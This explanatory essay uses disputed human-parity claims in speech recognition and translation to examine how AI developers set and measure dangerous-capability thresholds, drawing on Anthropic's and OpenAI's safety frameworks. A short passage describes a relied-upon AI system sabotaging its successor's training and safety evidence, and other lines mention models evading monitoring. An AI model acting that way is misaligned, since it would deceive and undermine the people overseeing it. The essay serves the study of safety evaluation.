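# What disputed claims of human parity teach about setting dangerous-capability thresholds for AI

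## Two claims of human parity and the safety thresholds they bear on

Human parity means that a system performs a stated task as well as a stated group of people. Microsoft researchers claimed it in 2016 for transcribing telephone conversations and in 2018 for translating Chinese news into English. Other researchers repeated the comparisons with different people, judges or test material and got different results.

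AI developers now use similar comparisons to decide how dangerous a model is. They set a capability threshold, a level of ability defined in advance, and commit to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached such a threshold in cybersecurity. Three weeks later, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. What measurements would show that either conclusion is true?

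The parity claims help answer this because the evidence behind them is unusually open. Both Microsoft teams described their tests in detail. One submitted its human transcripts to a language-data archive for publication, and the other released its translations and every rating, so outsiders had data to check.

### Telephone speech

Telephone conversation was among the hardest material in speech recognition because people speak without a script, hesitate and correct themselves mid-sentence. Researchers had started with easier tasks, moving from commands with a small vocabulary to newspaper articles read aloud and then broadcast news. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) tested their system on recordings from a 2000 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The test has two portions. In Switchboard,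 two people who have just met discuss an assigned topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, sometimes with several speakers on one line, and their speech is harder for both machines and people to transcribe.

The usual score for a transcript is its word error rate. A scoring program lines the transcript up with a reference transcript, counts the words that the transcriber substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

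WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker said the eight words "he was working in the city back then", and the transcript reads "and he is working in city back then". The transcript contains one substitution ("is" for "was"), one deletion ("the") and one insertion ("and"), so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Both the machine and the professionals often made errors like these in the Microsoft test. The measure gives every word the same weight, so replacing "was" with "is", which moves the man's job into the present, counts as much as dropping "the".

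On Switchboard the Microsoft system had a word error rate of 5.8%, against 5.9% for professional transcribers who met the recordings in the course of an ordinary week's work. On CallHome the system's rate was 11.0% and the professionals' 11.3%. (The paper's closing section prints the machine's two rates as the human ones. This is a slip, since the abstract and the results both have 5.9% and 11.3% for people.)

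The machine's lead was small, at roughly twenty words on Switchboard and sixty on CallHome, out of a little over 21,000 words in each portion. Xiong and colleagues found that the machine and the professional transcribers made much the same mistakes, mostly on short function words, with one large exception. On Switchboard, the machine wrote an acknowledgment such as "uh-huh" 29 times where the speaker had hesitated with "uh"; the transcribers did so 4 times. The two sounds have opposite functions in a conversation, since "uh-huh" invites the other person to carry on and "uh" holds the speaker's own turn. The transcribers left out more words than the machine did, most often "I". Two nearly equal error rates can therefore hide a difference that would matter to somebody studying how people take turns, but not to somebody who wants the gist of a call.

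The result also depended on which version of the system was tested. The full system pooled candidate transcripts from many neural networks, some trained to recognize sounds and others to predict likely word sequences. The best single acoustic model in the study, even with the best language models behind it, had error rates of 6.4% on Switchboard and 12.2% on CallHome. A combination of four closely related models reached 6.0% and 11.6%. Only the full system had lower error rates than the professional transcribers. If the team had stopped at either earlier stage, it would have reported that the same transcribers were still ahead on the same recordings.

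Xiong and colleagues wrote that "a single number is inappropriate to cite" for human performance, because people made almost twice as many errors on CallHome as on Switchboard. They also described their two human error rates as those of a trained professional doing industry-standard transcription, which is a narrower benchmark than the best that people can do. Their result compares one system with one kind of worker on two sets of recordings.

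### Chinese news

Word error rate works for speech because a recording has more or less one correct transcript, whereas a sentence has many correct translations. Automatic translation scores handle this badly because most of them measure how closely the wording matches a human reference. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) scored Google Translate's output with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap in wording. The same output scored 46.97 against a reference that translators had made by correcting Google's own output, but 17.70 against one that translators had written from scratch.

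The Microsoft team therefore had people rate the translations by direct assessment, in which a rater scores one translation at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, people who take on small paid tasks online. Each saw a Chinese sentence and a candidate English translation, and moved a slider to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. Because raters may score the same translation differently, the researchers also converted each score into its distance above or below that rater's own average. To check that raters were paying attention, they included some deliberately damaged translations and discarded the ratings of anyone who failed to notice the damage.

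The sentences came from the 2017 news test of the Conference on Machine Translation, an annual contest known as WMT. Microsoft entered several combined systems in its comparison. The best of them, Combo-6, chose among the candidate translations of nine separately trained models. The main result pools at least 1,827 ratings for each entry:

| Translation | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Combo-6 | 69.0 |
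| Professional translation from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| The contest's original human reference | 62.1 |
| Microsoft Translator, the public service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, the public service | 54.1 |

Hassan and colleagues claimed parity because a statistical test found no significant difference between their systems and the professional translation. The contest's original reference, also produced by people, scored almost seven points lower, level with a machine from the year before. Hassan and colleagues commissioned the professional translation partly because they knew the original contained errors, and this made their test harder to pass. But the gap between the two human translations means that "human quality" on this one set of news stories could have been 62 or 68, depending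 on which translation the team picked.

The ratings come from three rounds over the same sample of sentences, with fifteen raters in each round, nearly all of them the same people every time. Their large number is therefore good evidence that those raters would give similar scores again, but weaker evidence about other sentences. The team also tested three further samples, and on each of them the professional translation scored higher than the best Microsoft system, by 0.4, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these gaps was statistically significant, so parity held on every sample by the team's criterion, although the two ranked in the opposite order from the table.

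Hassan and colleagues qualified the claim in their paper's title. They wrote that the result need not carry over to other languages or kinds of text, especially where training data is scarce, and that it holds only relative to the human translations they used. They also denied that parity meant the machine was better than people or free of mistakes. In a sample of 500 sentences from Combo-6, they found incorrect words in 7.6%, missing words in 5.5% and errors in names of people, places and the like in 4.4%. They did not report the same percentages for the professional translation, so these figures cannot show whether the machine's errors were more or less common than a translator's.

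### From a test result to a safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models. These policies typically cover a few severe and irreversible risks to public safety and national security, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. For each risk, the developer sets a threshold at which it may pause a model's release or further development until sufficient safeguards are in place. The threshold could be an outcome the developer considers intolerable, or an amount of computing power used in training. Most developers have preferred to name a capability, as the Forum noted in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), although capabilities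 are only an indirect proxy for the harm that may follow.

The developer tests a model and decides whether the evidence shows that it has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must apply a mitigation, which is a safeguard such as tighter security, restricted use or a delay. Developers also commit to holding back if they have no effective safeguard ready. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of these policies found that commitment in every framework that existed at the time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. For a model at the High level, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before release. For a model at the Critical level, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

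Astra went through the whole sequence in four weeks. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for a firmer answer, it isolated the test environments, monitored the model's actions and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. Astra then scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in the model's training data. It built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI declared, based on that evidence, that Astra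 had reached the threshold. Two days later, it released the model with stronger protections, as described in *Safety overview* (2026), and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work.

The Astra finding needed no human baseline, meaning a measurement of how particular people perform under particular conditions. It depends on whether the model breaks into the browser unaided, although somebody still has to decide how many systems, and how well protected, are enough. Anthropic's finding on Opus 5.5 depended much more directly on a comparison with people. The company reasoned that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in that model. It wrote that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise". On AI research,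 it judged that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". These are negative parity claims, which say that the model does not perform the task as well as the stated people. They need as much proof as Microsoft's claim did, and an error has worse consequences. If Microsoft was wrong about news translation, some readers got a worse article than they expected, but if a developer is wrong that a model falls short of a weapons expert, it releases the model with safeguards designed for a weaker one.

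The thresholds change too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Saying that a model has or has not reached a threshold is therefore meaningful only for a particular version of the policy.

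Even with the policy fixed, a tester comparing a model with people must make four choices. The first is which people to use, who could be specialists at their best, professionals on a routine job or novices with a search engine. The second is who or what judges the work, since crowd workers may notice less than experts would. The third is the test material, which has to represent the real task, as two sets of telephone calls represented conversational speech. The fourth is the statistical rule, which sets how large a gap between model and people still counts as no gap, and how much evidence the tester needs before saying so.

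## Thresholds that use people as the yardstick

How a developer words a threshold determines whether a tester needs to compare the model with people. A human-equivalence threshold describes a model that could replace certain people. An uplift threshold describes a model that helps certain people do something they could rarely or never do without it. An outcome threshold describes a result, such as faster AI progress, regardless of who or what produces it.

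Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains all three. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) described the company's policy page in November, when the page's latest entry was a risk report from August.

### The current wording

Anthropic's clearest human-equivalence threshold concerns AI research. Its models would reach this threshold if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. No single copy of a model would have to be as good as a single researcher, because any number of copies could share the work within the cost limit. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, the copies could cost up to $5 billion. But the models would have to replace the staff "fully", so they would fall short if people still had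 to choose which experiments to run, even if the copies did everything else.

The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is about uplift. It covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons capable of catastrophic damage and to use them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one way to measure this. Testers ask novices to carry out a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without access to the model, and compare how often they succeed:

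uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 14 of 40 succeed with it, the rates are 10% and 35%, and the uplift is 25 percentage points. This trial includes no experts and does not compare the model's own skill with a person's. Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly", so two evaluators could accept the same 25 points and disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

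Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons combines replacement with uplift. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now stands in the way of developing such weapons. The threshold concerns harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs that could use the model to take a new weapon from design to use, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Evidence that the model can replace the specialist would come from what the team achieves.

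Anthropic compares that team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed year matters because small gains can add up. Suppose ten models come out in succession, and each raises the team's chance of success by three percentage points over the model before. The tenth model then puts the team 30 points ahead of where it started, but a baseline updated with each release would show only a three-point gain each time. The threshold for known weapons has no baseline year.

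AI research also has an outcome threshold, which Anthropic treats as a second way to reach the same level. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, and automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity is also closest to this kind, because OpenAI's description of it doesn't refer to human performance. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level, it explained that such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

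### Parity and danger

Suppose a model gives worse advice than any specialist would, but costs almost nothing and has ten million users. Ten of those users want to build a weapon, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.1. A human expert would have helped more, but hardly any of the ten could have found one willing to help.

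A human-equivalence threshold misses this model because the model replaces nobody. An uplift threshold covers it in principle, but a trial might not detect the uplift. With 40 novices in each group, most likely no one in either group would succeed, so the measured uplift would be zero. The phrase "significantly help" also covers only what the model does for each person, not how many people can use it, although the expected harm depends on both. A threshold that counted successful attacks would reflect the number of users, but a developer would learn that it had reached the threshold only after the attacks had happened.

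The same thing can happen in research. Suppose models do nine of a project's ten equally long stages a hundred times faster than people can, but cannot do the tenth at all. The project now takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original time, so the work goes about nine times faster. Yet the models have not fully substituted for anyone whose job includes the tenth stage. Progress may speed up by less than the work does, a distinction Anthropic makes in a footnote. Even so, an outcome threshold could detect an acceleration here that a threshold about replacing the staff could not.

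Another threshold in Anthropic's policy shows even more clearly that danger does not require parity. It concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system needs only a "moderate capacity" for acting on its own and for subterfuge, because most of the danger comes from its access and people's reliance on it. For example, a middling model that helps train its successor and produce the evidence about whether that successor is safe could do damage that a far more capable model could not do from a sealed test environment.

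Parity is therefore not necessary for danger. Parity on written questions may not be sufficient either, since a model could outscore experts on them but help nobody in practice. This could happen if the questions cover what experts know, while real projects fail for lack of laboratory skill, equipment or materials. A trial with novices would then find no uplift. Whether the model met a human-equivalence threshold would depend on the test. A developer would conclude that it had reached expert level if they used the written questions, but not if they watched a team attempt the whole project.

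Anthropic's wording for novel weapons handles this case fairly well. The model has to functionally substitute for the expert throughout the project, and the missing expertise has to be the main barrier. Another expert would not help a team that has experts but no materials, and neither would an equally good model. A claim of "no help in practice" also needs to specify who gets no help. A novice may be unable to use an answer that a team of recent PhDs could act on the same day, so a trial that finds no uplift among novices does not show whether a model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

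Parity with human experts is nearly sufficient for dangerous capability when the comparison covers the whole task, would-be attackers lack expertise, and they can access the model. Where those conditions hold, as they may for novel weapons, asking whether a model matches a specialist makes sense. A finding that it falls short of one is only weak evidence of safety. Anthropic judged that weaknesses in Opus 5.5 kept it from replacing scarce experts. That judgment was evidence about the novel-weapons threshold, but it had almost no bearing on what the model could do for someone with an undergraduate degree.

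### Anthropic's research threshold since 2024

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research, but it had one for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help. Anthropic said it set this threshold partly to have one in place while it worked out what the threats were. In October 2024 the company downgraded it to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require the next set of safeguards.

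The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. A model would reach it if it could do the whole job of one of the company's "entry-level, remote-only" researchers without human help, or if it could greatly speed up effective scaling, which is the combined growth of computing power and of the efficiency with which developers use it. In March 2025 Anthropic split the two abilities into separate levels with different safeguards.

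An entry-level researcher is a convenient yardstick because the company employs such people and knows what they do, but by early 2026 it was no longer easy to use. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A model over the threshold would have required a written case on the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Because the threshold was becoming hard to rule out, Anthropic had already committed to sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model crossed the threshold.

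Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The research threshold now referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean AI doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

The difference is large because progress compounds. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. Researchers who get twice as much done each week might produce a much smaller gain, for instance because their experiments still have to wait for computers.

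The July 2026 version also clarified that AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. For example, if easy ideas ran out and people working alone made progress at half the old rate, AI tools could double that rate and be responsible for half of all progress, but the overall rate would be unchanged. Anthropic excluded this scenario because there would be strong reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, but concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

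The wording no longer mentions an entry-level employee, but the measurement still depends on people. The company has to compare the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The baseline is how fast people made progress when they did most of the work themselves. Developers can no longer observe that directly because their researchers use AI every day, so they have to estimate it from the past.

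In less than two years, the human-equivalence part of the threshold went from one junior employee to the entire research staff. A good argument for the change is that a model that can do a junior researcher's job is not a catastrophe in itself, and the old wording treated parity as sufficient for danger. A good argument against it is that the lower bar gave an earlier warning, and Anthropic raised it within weeks of reporting that it was hard to show a model had not cleared it. In its current policy, Anthropic partly concedes this second point by saying that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible, but it does not set any.

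The outcome part also allows for early warning, because it covers a doubling that the company only expects. In November 2026, according to Zinner, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold based on its expectations for future models.

### Numbers or arguments

Anthropic's original policy was more specific about testing than the current one. It specified the evaluations in advance, required them every three months, and set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. It also called for a sixfold buffer in scale, so that the tests would give warning well before a model reached the threshold. One of its benchmarks also used people as a yardstick, with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

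Because of those numbers, Anthropic could tell when it had broken its own policy. In a review of the policy's first year, it found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late, which it could not have established if the policy had only required testing at sensible intervals. It also found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model answer many times and keeping the best attempt. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe.

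The review also shows why Anthropic dropped the numbers. The company could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so the sixfold buffer was an exact figure for something it could not measure. Its best tests changed so often that getting board approval in advance was impractical. It also argued that tests chosen beforehand may miss new risks or may trigger safeguards long before a model is dangerous. From October 2024, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

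In its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe and lets them choose the evidence. It admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may therefore be very different from another's. To address this, it would prefer that outside bodies decide which arguments are good enough.

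The worry about fixed tests is well founded. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all justify releasing models partly by putting an upper bound on the risk. A benchmark can only support an upper bound while models still fail much of it. Once a model solves everything, as Astra did on OpenAI's test of known software flaws, the score shows only that the model is at least that capable. The essay suggests moving to problems that nobody has solved. Such problems would stay hard for longer, but a threshold that uses people as the yardstick would have no human score to compare with.

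Putting a number in the threshold does not end the argument either. Anthropic set its threshold at "double the rate of progress", and in August 2026 it reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from figures in the unredacted version of the report that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although it agrees that the risk from them was low. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, whether the models have crossed it depends on how one measures capability and which earlier years serve as the baseline, and Anthropic left both to judgment.

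Much of the dispute comes from treating precision as a single choice, when a developer can be more precise closer to testing. Tests may become outdated, which is a good reason not to name the deciding tests years ahead. But a developer could still name them, and the scores that would count as reaching the threshold, a week before testing a particular model. It could then use its newest tests on every model without being able to choose its standard after seeing the results.

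### A measure without people

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that needs no human baseline, judge or exam. A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, a stage known as pretraining. Its pretraining loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity, the other common form of the measure, is e^L. If the model gave every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower values are better.

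*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki arguing for perplexity as a metric that could "inform shared safety standards". He proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported the proposal with reservations. They considered such a limit harder to game than a promise to write a good safety argument, because it involves a concrete number, but it can still be gamed. A model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to every word containing one. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity is infinite, even though it could be extremely capable. That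 trick would be obvious, but Larsen and colleagues expect there are subtler ones, and they want auditors to read the training algorithms and data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing the company's own loss curve along with a critique. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, he sees three drawbacks. The most serious is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the piece, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

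| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. A limit based on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as about equally capable, and likewise the three Sonnet versions, and it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

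Kaplan's other two objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. They would also have a reason to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two loss curves but not their values. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this problem fairly easily with a shared set of test texts.

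Another limitation of loss, which Pachocki himself raised, is that it is detached from any evaluation developers can act on. No particular loss value corresponds to the ability to help a novice build a weapon or to replace a research team. Companies could use loss to decide when to slow down together, but it cannot replace the thresholds in their frameworks.

According to oaoage, Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's outcome threshold is based on the last of these, so using it again requires estimating how fast people would have progressed without AI. The measures will also sometimes conflict, as loss and the capability index do for GPT-4.5 and o3. Developers would have to choose beforehand which measure takes precedence. Otherwise, they could pick whichever one put their newest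 model under the limit.

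## Which people, working under what conditions

A threshold that compares AI with people needs a human baseline, and a tester can make that baseline stronger or weaker by choosing who takes part and how they work. Between 1997 and 2017, speech researchers published human word error rates for telephone conversation ranging from 4% to 11.3%. The error rate of IBM's best system in 2017 fell inside that range, so the system matched or beat people by some of these figures but not by others.

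### The 4% figure

For years, the usual figure for human error in transcribing conversational speech was 4%. It comes from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), a review that compared people with machines on six collections of speech. The review cites a 1996 "personal communication" from A. Martin for the number. Xiong and colleagues called its actual source "ephemeral" and measured human performance themselves.

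Lippmann gives some detail about the source of the 4% figure, which was the average error rate of transcripts of Switchboard conversations typed by court reporters and temporary employees. Linguists and speech scientists checked more than 14,000 of the transcribed words by listening repeatedly to both sides of each call, examining the sound waveform, and voting on passages that were faint, fast or partly masked by the other speaker. But these were not the recordings used in the 2000 test, and following the reference does not lead to any data that could be re-scored.

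This did little harm in 1997, because a good machine had an error rate of 43% on the same kind of speech. A human rate of 3% or 8% would have supported the same conclusion. The exact human rate began to matter only when machines came within a percentage point or two of it.

In an experiment described in the same review, fifteen people transcribed spoken sentences from business publications. Their average individual error rate was 1.9%, but taking a majority vote among three listeners reduced it to 0.5%. Lippmann used the vote as the human score for these sentences, but used the individual average for another set where voting had halved the errors. Both choices were harmless when machines did about ten times worse. In a closer comparison, however, a machine could match the average individual on the business sentences and still make about four times as many errors as the three-person vote.

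### Two measurements of the same recordings

Microsoft took its human baseline from a large commercial vendor that already transcribed dozens of hours of audio for it every week. One person typed each transcript from scratch, and another listened again and corrected it. One week the researchers added the test recordings to the vendor's regular work "without further comment". The transcribers received the same audio segments as the machine, mostly short sentences or fragments from one side of a call. Hearing one side at a time made the speakers easier to tell apart, but the transcribers couldn't hear what the other person had just said.

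IBM's researchers doubted the result because the 5.9% error rate on Switchboard seemed high next to the old figure of 4%. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) describe a much more careful measurement of the same recordings. The transcription company Appen chose three transcribers and a senior checker for the quality of their past work. All four were native speakers of US English, and they studied the conventions behind the reference transcripts before they started. Each transcriber worked independently, listening to the recordings three or four times and spending 12 to 14 minutes on every minute of audio, or about 45 to 50 hours on the 3.7 hours in the test. The checker then reviewed each transcript, listening once or twice more.

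The scores, in percent of words, were as follows:

| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's transcriber 1, before checking | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before checking | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before checking | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2 | 7.6 |
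| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Saon and colleagues took the best checked transcript as human performance, with error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had lower error rates than Microsoft's vendor on both sets of calls, so IBM could have claimed to beat people by Microsoft's standard, but it had not reached parity on either set by its own. Saon and colleagues thought parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream for the CallHome task".

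Picking the best of three transcribers by their scores on the test itself favors the humans, since the winner may owe part of the lead to luck. The average of the three checked transcripts is a fairer benchmark, with an error rate of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. IBM's system is still behind on both, but by only 0.2 points on Switchboard, where it beats transcriber 1's checked transcript. The Switchboard verdict therefore depends on which of the three hand-picked professionals the system is compared with. On CallHome, all three professionals' unchecked transcripts comfortably beat the system.

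Most of the dispute is about CallHome, where the two human measurements differ by 4.5 points. Saon and colleagues traced the gap to omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers had dropped "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best. This is probably because IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation. Friends and relatives mumble, allude to things and use names a stranger doesn't know, and a listener who has heard ten minutes of a call can guess better than one who has heard only a four-second clip. The evidence that IBM's transcribers heard whole conversations is another personal communication, from the IBM team to Microsoft's.

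In Microsoft's reply, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) accepted that IBM had tried more thoroughly to find the limits of human accuracy, but pointed out that IBM had not found a limit either. Hiring more transcribers, or letting them confer about the passages on which they disagreed, would no doubt lower the error rate further. This raises, in their words, "the question of where to draw the line on human effort".

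Human accuracy depends on how carefully people work, so there is no natural line for a machine to cross. On another set of telephone calls, recorded for a 2003 evaluation, transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked very carefully, and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. The purpose of a comparison can still settle where the line should go. A company deciding whether to replace its transcription vendor should compare the machine with that vendor, as Microsoft did. But a paper with "human parity" in its title leads readers to think of what people can do when they try, and IBM's baseline suits that claim better. Microsoft's system also pooled the output of many neural networks, and its best single acoustic model had done worse than the vendor, so it seems fair to let the human baseline pool the work of several people too.

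More effort cannot remove every error, because some errors are disagreements about what to write down. Stolcke and Droppo adjusted the vendor's transcripts by trial and error to fit the reference's conventions, and admitted that this was effectively "cheating" on the transcribers' behalf. IBM taught its transcribers the conventions in advance. On a larger scale, *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compared two human transcripts of 1,126 Switchboard conversations, one of them a careful correction of the other. They differed in 5% of words, or 4.7% excluding broken-off words of a single sound. When two sets of human transcripts differ by as much as people's measured error rate, a lead of a tenth of a percentage point for either people or machines means very little.

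### A second human translation

In speech recognition, more careful transcribers made the human baseline harder to beat. Translation is more complicated because a good translation must be both accurate and readable, and a reviser can improve one at the expense of the other.

For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues ordered a new translation of the articles in Microsoft's test that had first appeared in Chinese. It came from a different vendor, whose service included a final check by a native English speaker. Professional translators then compared this version with the output of Combo-6, Microsoft's best system, without knowing which was which. Some judged how fully the English conveyed the Chinese (adequacy), and others judged how well it read (fluency).

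Judges who read whole articles preferred the new human translation for fluency in 61% of cases and the machine translation in 18%, with the rest ties. Läubli and colleagues report that judges did not prefer the new human translation for adequacy, although they had preferred the one Microsoft commissioned over the machine translation by 52% to 37%.

The numbers support that finding less strongly than its wording suggests. When judges read whole articles, the new human version still led the machine by 50% to 41%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When they read single sentences, it led by 46.6% to 34.6%. Applying the sign test that the paper uses elsewhere to the single-sentence shares gives a p-value of about 0.008, which would count as a clear preference for the human text. Changing the vendor therefore erased a detectable human lead only for whole articles, where the shares moved by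 only a few points.

The direct comparison of the two human translations is better evidence. Judges who read whole articles found Microsoft's commissioned version more adequate than the new one by 64% to 27%, and neither version significantly more fluent. One of the paper's authors, a native speaker of both languages, also marked errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The new version left out words carrying part of the meaning in 62 sentences, Microsoft's commissioned version in 22 and the machine's in 34. In one sentence, for example, the new version omits that executives had met with Apple "recently". Läubli and colleagues blame the omissions on what they call aggressive revision for fluency.

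The same count also covers the human translations, whereas Microsoft's study had reported error percentages only for the machine. At least one error appeared in 54% of the sentences in the commissioned translation, 69% in the new one and 79% in the machine's. Both professionals made fewer errors than the machine overall, but the machine did better on omissions than one professional and worse than the other. A tester who cared mainly about omissions could therefore have judged the machine better or worse than a professional, depending on which vendor they chose.

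### Human baselines in safety tests

Safety testers face the same decisions with less agreement about what counts as normal professional work. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical troubleshooting of laboratory experiments with viruses. Developers compare their models' scores on it with those of human experts as evidence about biological risk. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's Code World Model scored about as well as the experts, but no better than other openly available models. Meta ran only the 101 questions that need no images.

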